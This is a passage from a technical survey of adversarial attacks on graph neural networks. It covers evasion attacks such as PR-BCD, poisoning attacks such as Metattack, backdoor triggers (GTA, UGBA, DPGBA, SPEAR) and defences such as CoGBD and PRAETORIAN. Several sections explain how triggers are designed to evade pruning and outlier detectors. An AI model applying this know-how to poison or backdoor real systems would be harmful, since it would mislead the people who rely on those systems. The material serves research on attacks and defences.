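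Π(a) = P(a) if the entries of P(a) sum to at most ε; otherwise Π(a) = P(a − μ), with μ > 0 chosen so that the entries sum to ε

In the second case, PGD subtracts the same number μ from every entry before clipping, and finds μ by repeatedly halving an interval. Suppose the budget is 2 and a step gives (1.3, 0.9, 0.6, 0.1). Clipping alone gives a sum of 2.6, which exceeds the budget. With μ = 0.25, the result is (1, 0.65, 0.35, 0), which sums to 2.

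After the last step, the attacker gets back to whole edges by treating each entry as the probability of flipping that pair and drawing graphs at random. In the example, the first pair always flips, and in about 23% of draws the second and third both flip as well, which puts the graph over budget. Xu and colleagues made 20 draws, discarded those over budget and kept the most harmful of the rest.

The attack targeted all test nodes at once, with a shared budget of 5% of the graph's edges. On Cora, it raised the error of a graph convolutional network with fixed weights from 18.2% to 28.0%. A greedy gradient attack raised the error to 25.2%, and DICE, a simple method that deletes links within classes and adds links between them, raised it to only 18.9%. On Citeseer, the error rose from 28.9% to 37.1%. Evidently, gradients can be inaccurate for a single edge flip and still be useful in a search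 that revises all the flips together.

### Which loss the attacker should use

When an attack on many nodes has one shared budget, the attacker must also decide which nodes to use it on. Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, found that maximising the usual loss, cross-entropy, leads to poor choices. Cross-entropy is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives the true class, and it keeps growing as the model becomes more wrong. On PubMed, a citation network of 19,717 papers, an attack that maximised it used much of its budget on nodes that the model already misclassified. On large graphs, the researchers often saw the loss rise while the accuracy stayed the same.

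Xu and colleagues also tried a loss based on the classification margin, which stops rewarding the attacker once a node is wrong by a set amount. This avoids most of that waste, but it does not favour nodes that are close to flipping. In the worst case, according to Geisler and colleagues, the attacker uses all its allowed changes on nodes the model classifies confidently and flips none of them.

They first tried cross-entropy over only those nodes that the model still classified correctly. In a greedy attack on PubMed, accuracy fell twice as far as with ordinary cross-entropy. In PGD it hardly helped. Once a node flipped, it no longer counted in the loss, so the next projection could shrink the changes that had flipped it and the node could flip back. Their solution was

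tanh(max over c ≠ y of z(c) − z(y))

where z(c) is the model's score for class c before softmax. The curve is steep near a margin of zero and flat at both ends. The attacker therefore concentrates on undecided nodes and pushes each a safe distance past the boundary.

### Attacks on large graphs

PGD stores a number for every pair of nodes. On PubMed this takes about 20 GB of memory, and on arXiv, a citation graph of 169,000 papers, the full adjacency matrix alone would take 115 GB. Geisler and colleagues reduced the cost with projected randomised block coordinate descent (PR-BCD), which works on a block of b pairs at a time:

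1. Draw b pairs at random and set their flip probabilities to zero.
2. Take a gradient step on these pairs and project the result onto the budget, as in PGD.
3. Keep the pairs with a positive probability and replace the others with new random pairs. If more than half are positive, replace the lowest ones as well, so that half the block is new.
4. After a set number of rounds, stop replacing pairs, fine-tune the probabilities and draw whole graphs from them.

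Memory now depends on b rather than on N², but the attacker never examines most of the node pairs. In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023), an attack on arXiv used blocks of 1 million pairs for 200 rounds, which covers at most 1.4% of the 14 billion pairs. The attack still works, which suggests that large graphs have many harmful edges and that an attacker needs to find only some of them.

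On a small version of Cora, with a budget of 10% of the edges, PR-BCD lowered the accuracy of a graph convolutional network from 82.7% to 64.5%, while ordinary PGD lowered it to 66.2%. Block size matters more on larger graphs, though extra rounds can make up for a small block. On a graph of 2.4 million products, changing about 2% of the edges lowered accuracy below 60%, the accuracy of a neural network that ignores the edges.

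Geisler and colleagues also attacked single nodes in a graph of 111 million papers, classified by a GNN designed for that scale. With a budget of a quarter of the target's links, the attack succeeded about 90% of the time and fitted in 11 GB of memory. They extrapolated that earlier attacks would have needed about an exabyte, or a billion gigabytes. These results give upper bounds on the model's accuracy under attack, since a better search might find more damaging edges.

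SGA, an earlier attack by Li and colleagues, saves memory by considering only a small subgraph around the target and using a linear surrogate, which with two layers is the same as Nettack's. In Geisler and colleagues' comparison on arXiv, again with a budget of a quarter of the target's links, SGA fooled a fixed graph convolutional network on 58% of targets and PR-BCD on 92%. Against the linear model itself, the rates were much closer, at 83% for SGA and 91% for PR-BCD. Most of SGA's disadvantage therefore seems to come from attacking a surrogate instead of the victim. Geisler and colleagues suspect that restricting the attack to a subgraph also makes it less effective.

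### Learning to attack from queries

A black-box attacker who sees only predicted classes has no gradient to follow. Dai and colleagues (2018) instead trained a second neural network to guide the attack, using Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning. At each step, the attacker flips one edge in the current graph. After the last step, the attacker queries the victim model and receives a reward of 1 if the prediction is wrong and −1 if it is right. Over many attacks, the second network learns to estimate the final reward that each flip is likely to lead to, and the attacker picks the flip with the highest estimate.

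Each move changes the edge between a pair of nodes, so a graph with N nodes would again have about N²/2 moves to compare. Dai and colleagues choose the two nodes one at a time, which on Cora reduces the options compared per move from about 3.7 million to about 5,400.

They tested such attacks on both node and graph classification, but never changed features. Zügner and colleagues pointed out that on node classification the attack could only delete edges. Geisler and colleagues say it could handle the large e-commerce graph because its budget was one deletion, so only the target's surroundings mattered. The approach also needs many queries while the network is learning, which a real platform could limit or notice.

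### Injecting nodes

An attacker who opens new accounts chooses their features as well as their links. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022) proved in *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* that on an undefended linear GNN this freedom makes injection at least as harmful as modifying the existing graph. Suppose a modification attack links the target u to a node v. An injecting attacker can instead create a new node w, link it to both u and v, and set its features so that the effect on u is the same. The attacker can then adjust those features further to do more damage.

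In the proof, an injected node and a modified edge each use one unit of budget, although the injected node w also adds two edges and a full set of features. Weighting the two changes differently could change the result of the comparison.

The same freedom makes injected nodes easy to find. Chen, Yang and colleagues showed for the linear model that, as the attacker optimises w, its features never become more similar to the target's from one step to the next, and usually end up very unlike them. They measured the damage with a form of homophily that needs no labels:

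h(u) = sim(r(u), X(u)), where r(u) = Σ X(j)/√(dⱼdᵤ), summed over the neighbours j of u

Here sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 for features pointing in the same direction and negative for opposed ones. After injection, many nodes had values of h far outside the original graph's range.

A defender can exploit this by deleting every edge whose two ends have a similarity of, say, zero or less. On a homophilous graph, this removes few genuine edges and can remove all the injected ones. Some edges from a modification attack survive because they join two genuine nodes, whose features the attacker didn't invent. Chen, Yang and colleagues proved a version of this result for the simplified case where a node's features directly encode its class. They then tested it with GNNGuard, a defence that prunes edges between dissimilar nodes, and found that injection did almost no damage while modification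 still changed some predictions.

The attacker's response is to make similarity part of the objective. Chen, Yang and colleagues' version maximises

L + λ × (the average of h(w) over the injected nodes w)

where L is the victim's loss and λ sets how much damage the attacker gives up for disguise. The attacker thus looks for nodes that resemble their neighbours but still push the prediction the wrong way. In tests on 38 defended models and six datasets, Chen, Yang and colleagues report that this objective broke the pruning defences and clearly outperformed earlier injection attacks. A defence that only removes dissimilar neighbours therefore stops attackers who don't know about it, and gives much less protection against those who do.

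### GOttack

GOttack, which Alom, Ngo and colleagues published in 2025, uses the shape of the graph to narrow the search. It relies on graph orbits, the distinct positions a node can have in a small pattern. In a path of three nodes, for example, the two ends share an orbit because swapping them leaves the path unchanged, and the middle node has its own. Nettack does not use these positions when it scores candidate nodes. According to Ngo and colleagues, GOttack targets groups of nodes with equivalent positions and exploits the influence these groups have in gradient-based attacks.

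All four people behind GOttack also worked on the 2026 re-test of these attacks. In that test, with one change per target on Cora and a fixed graph convolutional network, GOttack flipped 29% of predictions, compared with 30% for Nettack and 32% for PR-BCD. Orbits may make the search simpler, but they did not lead GOttack to more harmful edges in this test.

### Attacks on graph transformers

Graph transformers pose a different problem, because parts of them have no useful gradient with respect to the edges. A transformer lets every node use information from every other node, and computes a weight, called attention, for each pair. Attention alone ignores edges, so most graph transformers add positional encodings, which are numbers describing where a node lies in the graph. Graphormer also adds a learned number to the attention between two nodes, chosen by the length of the shortest path between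 them. It has numbers for distances 2 and 3 but none for 2.4, so an attacker cannot measure the effect of adding a small fraction of an edge.

Foth, Gosch and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers*, built smooth versions of five graph transformers. They required each version to match the original exactly on ordinary graphs, change continuously from one graph to another, and add little computation. They could then run PR-BCD on the smooth version and test the resulting edge changes on the original.

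The smooth version of Graphormer gives an edge of probability p a length of 1/p, so an edge with a probability of 0.1 counts as ten steps, and an unlikely shortcut barely affects the distances. For a distance of 2.4, the model uses 0.6 times the number for distance 2 plus 0.4 times the number for distance 3.

The Spectral Attention Network (SAN) treats linked and unlinked pairs separately. For linked pairs, Foth and colleagues multiplied each pair's share of attention by the probability of the edge:

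α(i, j) = p(i, j) e^w(i, j) / Σₖ p(i, k) e^w(i, k)

where w(i, j) is the raw attention score. Unlinked pairs use 1 − p instead. SAN also takes its positional encodings from the eigenvectors of a matrix derived from A. The sign of an eigenvector is arbitrary, and its gradient is unstable when two eigenvalues are close, so they replaced the exact calculation with a first-order approximation. A third model, GRIT, uses the probabilities of random walks, which are already smooth and needed no special treatment.

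The results varied widely between tasks. On CLUSTER, an artificial task with one labelled node in each group, the transformers held up better than message-passing GNNs at small attack budgets. But random edge changes also did considerable harm there, because the task depends so heavily on the few labelled nodes. On Reddit discussion threads, which have no node features, random changes had little effect even when the attacker tried many and kept the best, so the gradients clearly helped the attacker find harmful changes that random search missed.

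The most realistic test used fake-news detection, in which each graph is a tree of accounts that retweeted a story. Foth and colleagues injected real accounts from other trees, so the attacker did not have to invent features, and they required the result to remain a valid retweet tree. Changing 2% of the edges could halve a model's accuracy, and an ordinary graph convolutional network was much more robust than some of the transformers. SAN was surprisingly robust on this task, but on the Reddit threads, edge changes computed to attack a graph convolutional network had harmed it more than the attack designed for SAN, possibly because approximating the eigenvectors made the gradients noisy. Foth and colleagues therefore ran nine attacks and compared the models using the strongest one for each budget. They used only 50 test graphs per dataset, and the results concern small graphs because most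 graph transformers need memory that grows with the square of the number of nodes.

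## Poisoning and backdoor attacks, which change the training graph

A poisoned edge changes the model's weights as well as its predictions, so the attacker has a two-level problem of searching over altered graphs and training a model on each one. Testing every possible first edge flip on Cora would take 3.7 million training runs, or about six weeks at one second each.

A gradient saves most of that work, but only if it includes both effects of an edge. Suppose a model has a single parameter w and gives a node the score a × w, where a is the weight of the node's edge. Training starts from w = 0 and takes one gradient step of size 0.5 on the loss ½(aw − 1)². The gradient at w = 0 is −a, so w becomes 0.5a and the score becomes 0.5a². At a = 1, the derivative of the score with respect to a is 1. An evasion attacker, who treats w as fixed at 0.5, would calculate 0.5, half the true value.

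### Metattack

Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, applied the same idea to a whole training run. Their attack, Metattack, first "unrolls" training, which means writing it out as T steps of gradient descent:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − α ∇θ L_train(θₜ, A)

Here α is the step size. The adjacency matrix A appears in every step, so the final weights depend on it, and the chain rule gives

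dL_atk/dA = ∂L_atk/∂A + (∂L_atk/∂θ_T) × (dθ_T/dA)

where L_atk is the loss that the attacker wants to raise. The first term is the gradient that an evasion attacker would use. The second is the effect of an edge through the weights, which builds up from step to step:

dθₜ₊₁/dA = dθₜ/dA − α × d/dA [∇θ L_train(θₜ, A)]

It starts at zero, because the initial weights don't depend on the graph. The sum of both terms is the meta-gradient.

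The attacker usually doesn't know the labels of the test nodes, so L_atk has to use a substitute for the test loss. One version of Metattack raises the loss on the labelled training nodes. Another trains a model on the clean graph, treats its predictions for the unlabelled nodes as their true labels, and raises the loss on those nodes.

Metattack then flips edges greedily. It multiplies each entry of the meta-gradient by 1 − 2Aᵢⱼ, which is 1 for a missing edge and −1 for an existing one, so a high score always marks a harmful flip. It makes the highest-scoring permitted flip, retrains the surrogate on the new graph and repeats. A budget of 5% of Cora's edges allows 271 flips, which require 271 unrolled training runs.

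Each of those runs needs a lot of memory because Metattack, like PGD, stores a number for every pair of nodes, and it must also keep the intermediate results from all T steps until it has worked backwards through them. Zügner and Günnemann proposed an approximation that needs less memory. It treats the weights at each step as constants and adds up the ordinary gradients.

"Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning", which introduced Metattack, reported that a graph convolutional network trained on the altered graph could do worse than a simple model that ignored the links altogether. The attacker still has to guess how the victim will train, because Metattack unrolls the training of a linear surrogate, and a victim with another architecture, optimiser or starting point will arrive at different weights.

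### Poisoned labels

Some attackers can't edit links but can influence labels, for instance as crowd workers who label the data. The two-level problem is the same, with the labels Y in place of A. A few false labels can have a large effect, because message passing spreads what the model learns from one labelled node to its neighbourhood. The usual Cora experiment has only 140 training labels, so seven false ones make up 5%.

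*Rethinking Label Poisoning for GNNs* (Lingam, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2024) found serious evaluation errors throughout the earlier work on these attacks. In one, experimenters poisoned the training labels but left clean labels in the validation set, which a developer uses to choose settings and to decide when to stop training. The usual Cora split has 500 validation labels, and a developer who had 500 trustworthy labels would do better to train on them. Correcting the evaluation changed the measured strength of the attacks by about 9% on average. Earlier claims that GNNs do or don't withstand false labels are therefore unreliable.

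### Models with features from language models

The classic experiments describe each paper by its words, as in Cora's 1,433 columns. Many developers now use a language model to turn a node's text into a vector instead. *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (Ma, Wang and Yan, 2026) tested whether such features help against poisoning. It combined eight ways of making features with three GNNs, which gave 24 victim models. The GNNs were a graph convolutional network, GraphSAGE and a graph attention network, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour. The attacker knew the whole graph, the texts and the training labels but not the victim model.

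Six attacks changed links. Three of them, including Nettack, targeted single nodes, with one or five changes per target. The other three aimed to lower overall accuracy. They were Metattack, DICE and an attack that concentrates its changes on vulnerable nodes. Three more attacks rewrote training texts by adding typos, swapping words or paraphrasing sentences. The four datasets were Cora, PubMed, a sample of Amazon products and a sample of computer science papers from 2023 or later.

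With five changes per target, Nettack cut the accuracy of a graph convolutional network with simple word features to 58.15% on Cora's target nodes. The best language-model variant, KEA, kept an accuracy of 67.56%. Every target had more than ten links, so the attacker could not outnumber the genuine neighbours, as was possible in the 2018 experiments, but the attack still reduced accuracy substantially.

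Ma and colleagues also report the relative drop in accuracy, which is the accuracy lost divided by the accuracy on the clean graph. This measure separates models that resist the attack from models that merely start higher. KEA and the model with simple features both started at about 85%, but KEA's relative drop was 20.61%, against 31.96% for simple features. A variant with features from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large was also more accurate under attack than simple features, at 61.05%, but only because it started higher, at about 90%. Its relative drop was 31.89%, almost the same as for simple features.

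The team concludes that language-model features make GNNs consistently more robust to targeted attacks, but their tables contain clear exceptions, mostly among graph attention networks. On Cora, a graph attention network with OpenAI features had a larger relative drop than one with simple features (36.96% against 33.35%) and lower accuracy under attack. On the recent computer science papers, six of the eight variants had a larger relative drop than simple features, but seven still finished with higher accuracy.

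The results under Metattack were similar. When the attack changed 20% of the edges, the graph convolutional network kept 74.60% on Cora with simple features and 80.60% with features from E5-Large, a small language model. On PubMed, features from LLaMA-2 did worse than simple ones, at 73.05% against 74.12%.

GraphSAGE withstood the link attacks best of the three GNNs. Ma and colleagues suggest this is because it keeps a node's own representation separate from the average of its neighbours' representations, so false neighbours can't dilute it. In the averaging example from the first section, this separation would be like giving the node's own score more weight than each neighbour's. They add that the model can also rely on good text features when the links are misleading.

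The text attacks did much less damage. Simple features lost at most 7.93% of their accuracy to them, compared with up to 15.49% under Metattack. But the comparison favours the link attacks, because the text attacks altered only the training texts, which belong to 10% of the nodes. The text attacks were also designed to evade language models, not to target the GNN, and the team then put the altered texts into the training data. Combining the two kinds of attack sometimes did much more damage than either alone. On PubMed, Metattack alone left the E5-Large variant at 84.71% accuracy, and adding paraphrased texts lowered it to 77.08%.

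A language model may have been trained on Cora's papers, and perhaps on their subjects, so the team included papers from 2023 or later. This precaution works for GPT-3.5, whose training data end in 2021, but three of the eight feature makers use models released in 2024. A second check, in which the team fine-tuned E5-Large with different amounts of test data mixed into its training data, is more convincing. More leakage raised accuracy, but the relative drop hardly changed, and the advantage over simple features remained without any leakage.

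All nine attacks existed before the test, and none was an adaptive attack on language-model features. The results therefore show how these models perform against an attacker who doesn't know about those features. The attacker in the next experiment might know about them.

### How a backdoor works

Unlike Metattack, a backdoor attack leaves ordinary predictions alone and makes the model give one chosen answer whenever a trigger is present. For a node classifier, it usually takes five steps:

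1. The attacker chooses a small set of nodes to poison.
2. For each one, the attacker generates a trigger, typically a subgraph of about three new nodes with their own features.
3. The attacker links the trigger to the chosen node.
4. The attacker changes the chosen node's label to the target class, such as "honest".
5. The owner trains on the poisoned graph, and the model learns to associate the trigger with the target class. The attacker can later attach a trigger to any other node to get the same prediction.

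Generating the trigger is again a two-level problem. Liu and Li (2025), in *Cross-Paradigm Graph Backdoor Attacks with Promptable Subgraph Triggers*, write the outer level as choosing triggers that minimise

Σ L(f(vᵢ with its trigger), target class)

and the inner level as training the classifier on clean and poisoned nodes together. Their attack, like its predecessors, alternates between the two on a surrogate model.

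Researchers measure a backdoor attack by its attack success rate, the share of test nodes with a trigger that the model puts in the target class. *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* (Pan and Chen, 2026) tests attacks that poison 565 nodes of the arXiv citation graph, a third of one percent of the total. One attack succeeded on 99.14% of triggered nodes. The poisoned model's accuracy on clean nodes was 65.51%, compared with 65.17% for a model trained on the clean graph, so an owner who checked only accuracy would not notice the attack.

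Step 4 is often the hardest in practice. A fraudster can open three accounts and link them to a fourth, but the bank decides which accounts it labels honest. Some attackers avoid the problem by poisoning only nodes that already belong to the target class, which researchers call a clean-label attack.

Backdoors also work on models that generate graphs. *BadGraph* (Ye, Chen and Dai, 2025) poisoned a model that designs molecules from text descriptions, so that a trigger phrase in the description made the model include a substructure chosen by the attacker. Poisoning 24% of the training data gave a success rate above 80%.

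### How the triggers avoid detection

The earliest attacks attached the same subgraph to every node, so defenders could look for a fixed pattern. In *Graph Backdoor* (2021), Xi, Pang and colleagues introduced GTA, which trains a generator to produce a different trigger for each node. GTA's triggers have no common shape, but their features often differ from those of the surrounding nodes.

Pan and Chen measured this with feature-based homophily, which compares a node with its neighbours, much like the measure Chen, Yang and colleagues used for injected nodes. On the arXiv graph, clean nodes averaged 0.83 and GTA's trigger nodes averaged −0.10. A defender can therefore use a method called Prune, which deletes edges between dissimilar nodes, to remove GTA's triggers.

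*Unnoticeable Backdoor Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2023) proposed both Prune and an attack that evades it, UGBA. UGBA adds a term to the generator's loss that favours triggers that resemble the node they attach to. Its trigger nodes averaged 0.80 on the same measure, almost the same as clean nodes. UGBA also selects representative nodes to poison, so it needs fewer of them.

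A trigger can resemble its neighbour and still be unusual in the graph as a whole. Zhang, Lin and colleagues used this in *Rethinking Graph Backdoor Attacks* (2024) to build an outlier detector. It trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs each node's data, and flags the nodes that are reconstructed badly. Like Dai, Lin and colleagues, they also published an attack that gets past their own defence. The attack, DPGBA, trains its trigger generator against a second network that classifies nodes as triggers or genuine, until that network can no longer distinguish them.

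CP-GBA, the attack by Liu and Li, instead builds its triggers from real data. To imitate the target class, it samples small subgraphs around nodes of that class, groups them by similarity and keeps a representative of each group as a trigger. For each node, it then picks the trigger whose nodes are on average most similar to that node. Optimisation alters the triggers afterwards.

Liu and Li designed CP-GBA mainly to work when the attacker doesn't know how the victim trains. On PubMed, GTA succeeded 88.8% of the time against a graph convolutional network trained on labels. The rate fell to 31.5% when the victim used contrastive learning, which learns representations by comparing altered copies of the graph, and to 21.3% when the victim adapted a pretrained model with prompts, which are learned additions to the input. They therefore optimise their triggers together with such prompts, using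 a frozen encoder, and report higher success rates than earlier attacks across all three kinds of training.

SPEAR, another recent attack, hides the trigger in the poisoned node's features and adds no nodes or edges. In Pan and Chen's tests, it changed about 2% of those features.

### Dropping edges at random

RIGBD detects nodes whose predictions depend on a trigger, whereas Prune and outlier detection search for unusual triggers. It removes edges at random, reruns the model and measures how much each node's prediction varies. A poisoned node's predicted class usually depends on the edge that joins it to the trigger, so the prediction changes a lot when that edge is removed. Predictions for clean nodes with several similar neighbours change less. RIGBD then trains the model to be less confident in the labels of the nodes identified as poisoned.

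SPEAR defeats this test because no edge leads to the trigger. When Pan and Chen dropped edges around SPEAR's poisoned nodes, the predictions for those nodes varied no more than those for clean nodes. The table shows the attack success rates they report on the arXiv graph, in percent. The last column is for CoGBD, their own defence.

| Attack | No defence | Prune | Outlier detection | RIGBD | CoGBD |
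| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GTA | 92.72 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| UGBA | 99.14 | 92.73 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 2.88 |
| DPGBA | 96.75 | 0.16 | 96.86 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| SPEAR | 96.56 | 98.91 | 72.55 | 96.61 | 0.00 |

UGBA gets past Prune, and DPGBA gets past outlier detection, as their designers intended. Prune works well against DPGBA here because DPGBA's triggers look like ordinary nodes but not like their neighbours. But it failed on Flickr, a network of photographs, where DPGBA still succeeded 91.67% of the time.

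RIGBD's results against subgraph triggers vary widely between teams. Pan and Chen found attack success rates below 15% on all four of their graphs. Feng, Ma and Dai (2025), in *Backdoor or Manipulation?*, found rates below 6%, with one exception. But Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma*, measured an average of 55.40%.

| Attack success under RIGBD (%) | Pan and Chen | Feng and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
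| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GTA on arXiv | 0.00 | 49.75 | 94.64 |
| UGBA on arXiv | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| UGBA on PubMed | 11.76 | 5.81 | 95.48 |
| DPGBA on Cora | 12.40 | 0.47 | 75.48 |

The number of poisoned nodes explains at most some of this. Yang and colleagues poisoned 10 nodes on Cora, whereas Pan and Chen poisoned 40. But on the arXiv graph, both teams poisoned 565 nodes with three-node triggers, and one found that RIGBD stopped the GTA attack completely while the other found that it did nothing. Yang and colleagues tuned each attack for strength before applying any defence, which may have affected their results. All three teams were comparing RIGBD with a defence of their own, so none of these figures comes from a neutral test.

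### CoGBD and feature homophily

In May 2026, two teams published defences that look for a property every effective backdoor should have. Pan and Chen's CoGBD relies on the low feature homophily of poisoned nodes and triggers. They argue that a trigger must push the node's representation towards the target class. A subgraph trigger does this through the node's neighbours and a feature trigger through the node itself, so either way the node no longer matches its neighbourhood.

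CoGBD trains a network to reconstruct two things for each node: its features x, and the sum m of its neighbours' features. With x̂ and m̂ for the reconstructions, the node's error is

e = ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖m − m̂‖² + β‖x − m̂‖²

The third term is large when the node doesn't match its reconstructed neighbourhood. The weights α and β set the balance between the terms. CoGBD treats the 3% of nodes with the largest errors as suspicious and cuts the edges of suspected triggers. It then trains a classifier that learns the ordinary labels but unlearns those of suspected poisoned nodes.

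CoGBD flags a fixed 3% of nodes, or about 4,100 of the roughly 137,000 in the poisoned arXiv training graph. Only 2,260 nodes, including the triggers, are the attacker's, so at least 1,800 of the flagged nodes must be clean. To limit the harm from these false positives, CoGBD weights nodes in training according to their errors. Without these weights, clean accuracy under GTA fell from 65.08% to 60.51%.

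CoGBD reduced SPEAR's success rate, which had been between 92.84% and 100%, to 7.27% on PubMed and zero on the other three graphs. With CoGBD, the subgraph attacks had a success rate of at most 2.88%.

Pan and Chen also prove that any effective backdoor lowers average feature homophily, but the drop must be large enough for a defence to detect. On Flickr, feature homophily averaged 0.31 for SPEAR's poisoned nodes and 0.32 for clean nodes. CoGBD still stopped the attack there, presumably because its other two error terms contributed. The attacks in the main experiments predate CoGBD, and an attacker who knew about it could add its error to the trigger generator's loss, as UGBA did with similarity.

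### PRAETORIAN and the attacker's dilemma

PRAETORIAN, by Yang and colleagues, starts from the influence a trigger needs to flip a prediction. An attacker can spread that influence over many trigger nodes, which together form an unusually regular pattern, or concentrate it in a few, each of which must have an unusually large effect. PRAETORIAN computes a score for each possibility.

The first score, internal correlation, comes from an autoencoder that hides a node's features and reconstructs them from its surroundings. The score is 1 divided by the reconstruction loss, so a node that is easy to predict gets a high score, whereas CoGBD flags nodes with large errors. Both criteria can work because a trigger node may be easy to predict from the rest of its trigger and still fit badly with the neighbourhood to which the attacker attached it.

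For the second score, external influence, PRAETORIAN blanks out a node's features and measures how much its neighbours' predicted probabilities change on average. It combines the two scores, passes high scores from triggers to the labelled nodes next to them, and ranks those labelled nodes. If the ranking shows two separate groups, it flags the nodes above the largest gap; otherwise it flags none. It therefore doesn't have to flag a fixed share of nodes, as CoGBD does. PRAETORIAN then trains a final classifier on the remaining nodes and makes it unlearn the link between the flagged nodes and the target class.

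Ablations on the arXiv graph support using both scores. When the defence used only internal correlation, GTA still succeeded 95.99% of the time and DPGBA 0.02%. When it used only external influence, GTA succeeded 0.01% of the time and DPGBA 92.65%.

Across four attacks and four graphs, PRAETORIAN cut the average attack success rate from 85.01% to 0.55%. Clean accuracy averaged 68.83%, compared with 69.45% for models trained on clean graphs. Much of this reduction in attack success came from unlearning. When the team instead deleted the flagged nodes and retrained normally, attacks still succeeded 66.07% of the time on average. This was partly because some poisoned nodes had escaped detection, but Pan and Chen also point to triggers like DPGBA's, which imitate the target class so well that even a model trained on a cleaned graph responds to them. Such triggers work as ordinary evasion attacks,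 which cleaning the training data can't prevent.

Yang and colleagues also ran adaptive attacks against their own defence, PRAETORIAN. The most successful used a single-node trigger, which has no internal pattern, and poisoned only nodes already in the target class, which makes the trigger's influence hard to see. With ten poisoned nodes on Cora, a version of DPGBA succeeded 53.74% of the time without a defence and 18.09% of the time with PRAETORIAN, which found only 28% of the poisoned nodes. With 40 poisoned nodes, PRAETORIAN found 60.5% of them and the success rate fell to 0.44%.

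A second adaptive attack added random noise to larger triggers and poisoned more nodes. It could exceed 80% success only with at least 80 poisoned nodes or very large triggers. Clean accuracy then fell by 10% or more, which an owner would probably notice. An attack optimised with full knowledge of the defence had almost no success.

These results suggest that the dilemma holds for subgraph triggers, though an 18% success rate would still let through about two of a fraudster's ten accounts. The experiments do not include SPEAR, whose feature trigger sits on the poisoned node itself. Such a trigger may have little effect on the node's neighbours, so PRAETORIAN's second score could miss it.

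### Many models instead of one detector

RGMoE, a defence by Feng and colleagues, trains up to 48 small GNNs, called experts, and a router that selects which of them to use for each node. It does not need to find the poisoned nodes before training. In an ordinary mixture-of-experts model, about 20% of the experts already resisted the UGBA attack, but the router seldom selected them.

RGMoE changes how both the experts and the router are trained. It penalises experts for relying on the same neighbours, so a trigger can mislead some of them without misleading all. It then finds nodes where the experts disagree strongly and trains the router to be less confident in the usual answer there. With 48 experts, GTA, UGBA and DPGBA had average success rates of at most 3.24% on each of four graphs, but with 12 experts, DPGBA's rate exceeded 25% on three of them.

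RGMoE also gave some protection against attacks that change edges without using triggers. When PR-BCD changed 10% of the arXiv graph's edges, RGMoE had 39.94% accuracy and an ordinary graph convolutional network had 34.52%. The ordinary network had reached 64.45% without the attack, so most of the accuracy loss remained even with RGMoE.

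## Defences that clean the graph or harden the model

Backdoor defences look for triggers, while most other defences deal with attackers who add or remove ordinary edges. Some of these other defences clean the graph before training. Others learn a new graph during training, change how a node combines information from its neighbours, or train the model on attacked graphs. Nearly all of them assume that harmful edges differ from genuine ones in some measurable way, so an attacker who knows the assumption can look for harmful edges that don't differ in that way.

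### Deleting edges between dissimilar nodes

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019) proposed one of the simplest defences in *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data*. They noticed that attacks add edges more often than they remove them, and tend to link the target to nodes with different features. Their defence computes the feature similarity of each pair of connected nodes and deletes the edges where it is low. Any GNN can then be trained on the remaining graph.

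For features that record which words a paper contains, they used the Jaccard similarity

J(u, v) = M₁₁/(M₀₁ + M₁₀ + M₁₁)

where M₁₁ is the number of words that papers u and v share, and M₀₁ and M₁₀ count the words that only one of them contains. Suppose u contains "graph", "neural", "network" and "training", and v contains "graph", "network" and "kernel". They share two of five distinct words, so J = 0.4. If an attacker links u to a paper that contains only "protein" and "enzyme", J is 0 and the defence deletes the edge.

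The idea of deleting edges between dissimilar papers came from an experiment on one paper in the Cora citation dataset. After a Nettack attack, a graph convolutional network misclassified the paper with 99.8% confidence. Wu, Wang and colleagues then retrained the network with a learnable weight on each edge. The retrained network classified the paper correctly with 91.2% confidence and gave low weights to most edges between papers with no words in common. Deleting those edges before training takes less computation than learning edge weights and adds no parameters to the model.

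In the main test, the defence deleted only edges between nodes with a similarity of exactly zero. Under attack by Nettack, the model correctly classified 2.5% of 40 target nodes on Cora without the defence and 60% with it. On Citeseer, the share rose from 2.5% to 77.5%. Accuracy on the clean graphs hardly changed.

The method cannot restore genuine edges that an attacker has removed, and, as *DefenseVGAE* (2020) notes, it only works when node features are available. It is also easy to evade, because at a threshold of zero a hostile paper only needs to share one word with the target. Raising the threshold would remove genuine edges. In one of the team's examples, a genuine link had a similarity of only 0.113.

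### Low-rank approximation

Entezari, Al-Sayouri and colleagues (2020), in *All You Need Is Low (Rank)*, cleaned the adjacency matrix without comparing nodes. They used the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple patterns:

A = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each u and v is a list with one number per node. The singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … measure the strength of the patterns, and the strongest patterns tend to reflect broad structure such as communities. The defence keeps only the first r patterns and trains a graph convolutional network on the result. It treats the feature matrix in the same way.

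The defence assumes that an attack on one node is too small to affect the strongest patterns. Nettack makes d + 2 changes for a target with d links, and Entezari and colleagues calculate that the largest singular value of these changes is √(d + 2), or 3 for a target with seven links. They argue that the approximation removes the attack if every pattern it keeps has a singular value larger than √(d + 2). They report that the defence cut Nettack's success rate from 98% to 36% on Citeseer, where fewer than 1% of nodes have more than 20 links.

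An adversarial edge can partly survive a low-rank approximation of the graph. Take two groups of three nodes, and link every node to itself and to the rest of its group. The adjacency matrix has two patterns, each with a singular value of 3. An attacker then adds one edge between the groups, which on its own has a singular value of only 1. If the defence keeps the two strongest patterns of the altered matrix, the added edge still has a weight of 0.56, while the genuine edges keep weights above 0.96. The added edge survives because part of it fits the patterns that the defence retains, and an attacker can look for edges that fit them better.

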